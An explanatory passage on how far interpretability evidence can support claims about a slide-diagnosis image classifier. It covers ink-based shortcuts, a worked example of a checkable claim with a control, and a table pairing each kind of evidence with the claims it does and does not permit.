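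### Writing the claim

Tagade and Rumbelow hope their method will let people check whether a model relies on sensible features and will "therefore perform reliably in deployment". That inference is too strong, because a classifier can rely on sensible features and still fail on images from a new camera.

A checkable claim would be more specific. For example, a hospital might write: "In version 3.1, digitally removing blue pen lines from 400 slides from our laboratory changed the diagnosis on 31 of them (7.8%; 95% interval 5.5% to 10.8%). Removing strips of the same size from elsewhere on the slides changed the diagnosis on two." The claim includes the version, the edit and the source of the slides, and the control shows that the editing itself had little effect. The hospital would need to test again after any change to the classifier.

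Even if removing the ink changed none of the 400 diagnoses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a laboratory that examines 100,000 such slides a year would have about 750 diagnoses that depend on ink.

The table applies this to the slide classifier, except in the last two rows. It assumes that each experiment was done well.

| Evidence obtained | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
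|---|---|---|
| Blue streaks in the malignant prototype | Such streaks may help raise the malignant score in a synthetic image, so ink is worth testing | The classifier relies on ink on real slides |
| No streaks in the prototype | This method, with these settings, did not reveal ink | The classifier ignores ink |
| A deletion mask over a pen line on one slide | Replacing that region with the chosen filling lowers the score on this slide | Ink generally affects the diagnosis |
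| Lower accuracy on slides with ink than on slides without it | The classifier does worse on the first set of slides | Ink causes the difference |
| Experts notice more ink in the malignant counterfactual images | Ink is a strong suspect | Ink has a large effect, or any effect on real slides |
| Switching off an internal "ink" feature lowers the malignant score | This feature contributes to the score on the tested slides | The classifier has no other way of using ink |
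| Removing ink from real slides changes diagnoses, while control edits do not | This edit changes the diagnosis at about the measured rate on similar slides | The rate is the same for other inks or other hospitals |
| Predictions made from the pictures in advance prove right on new slides | The analysis helps predict behaviour on similar slides, if people without the pictures do worse | The classifier is safe to use |
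| Photographs of a feeder alone get the label "hummingbird" | A feeder can be enough for the classification | This happens often in use |
| Sensible-looking features carry most of the weight in a landing system | The output layer gives these features a large weight | The system has no shortcuts, or its predictions are reliable |
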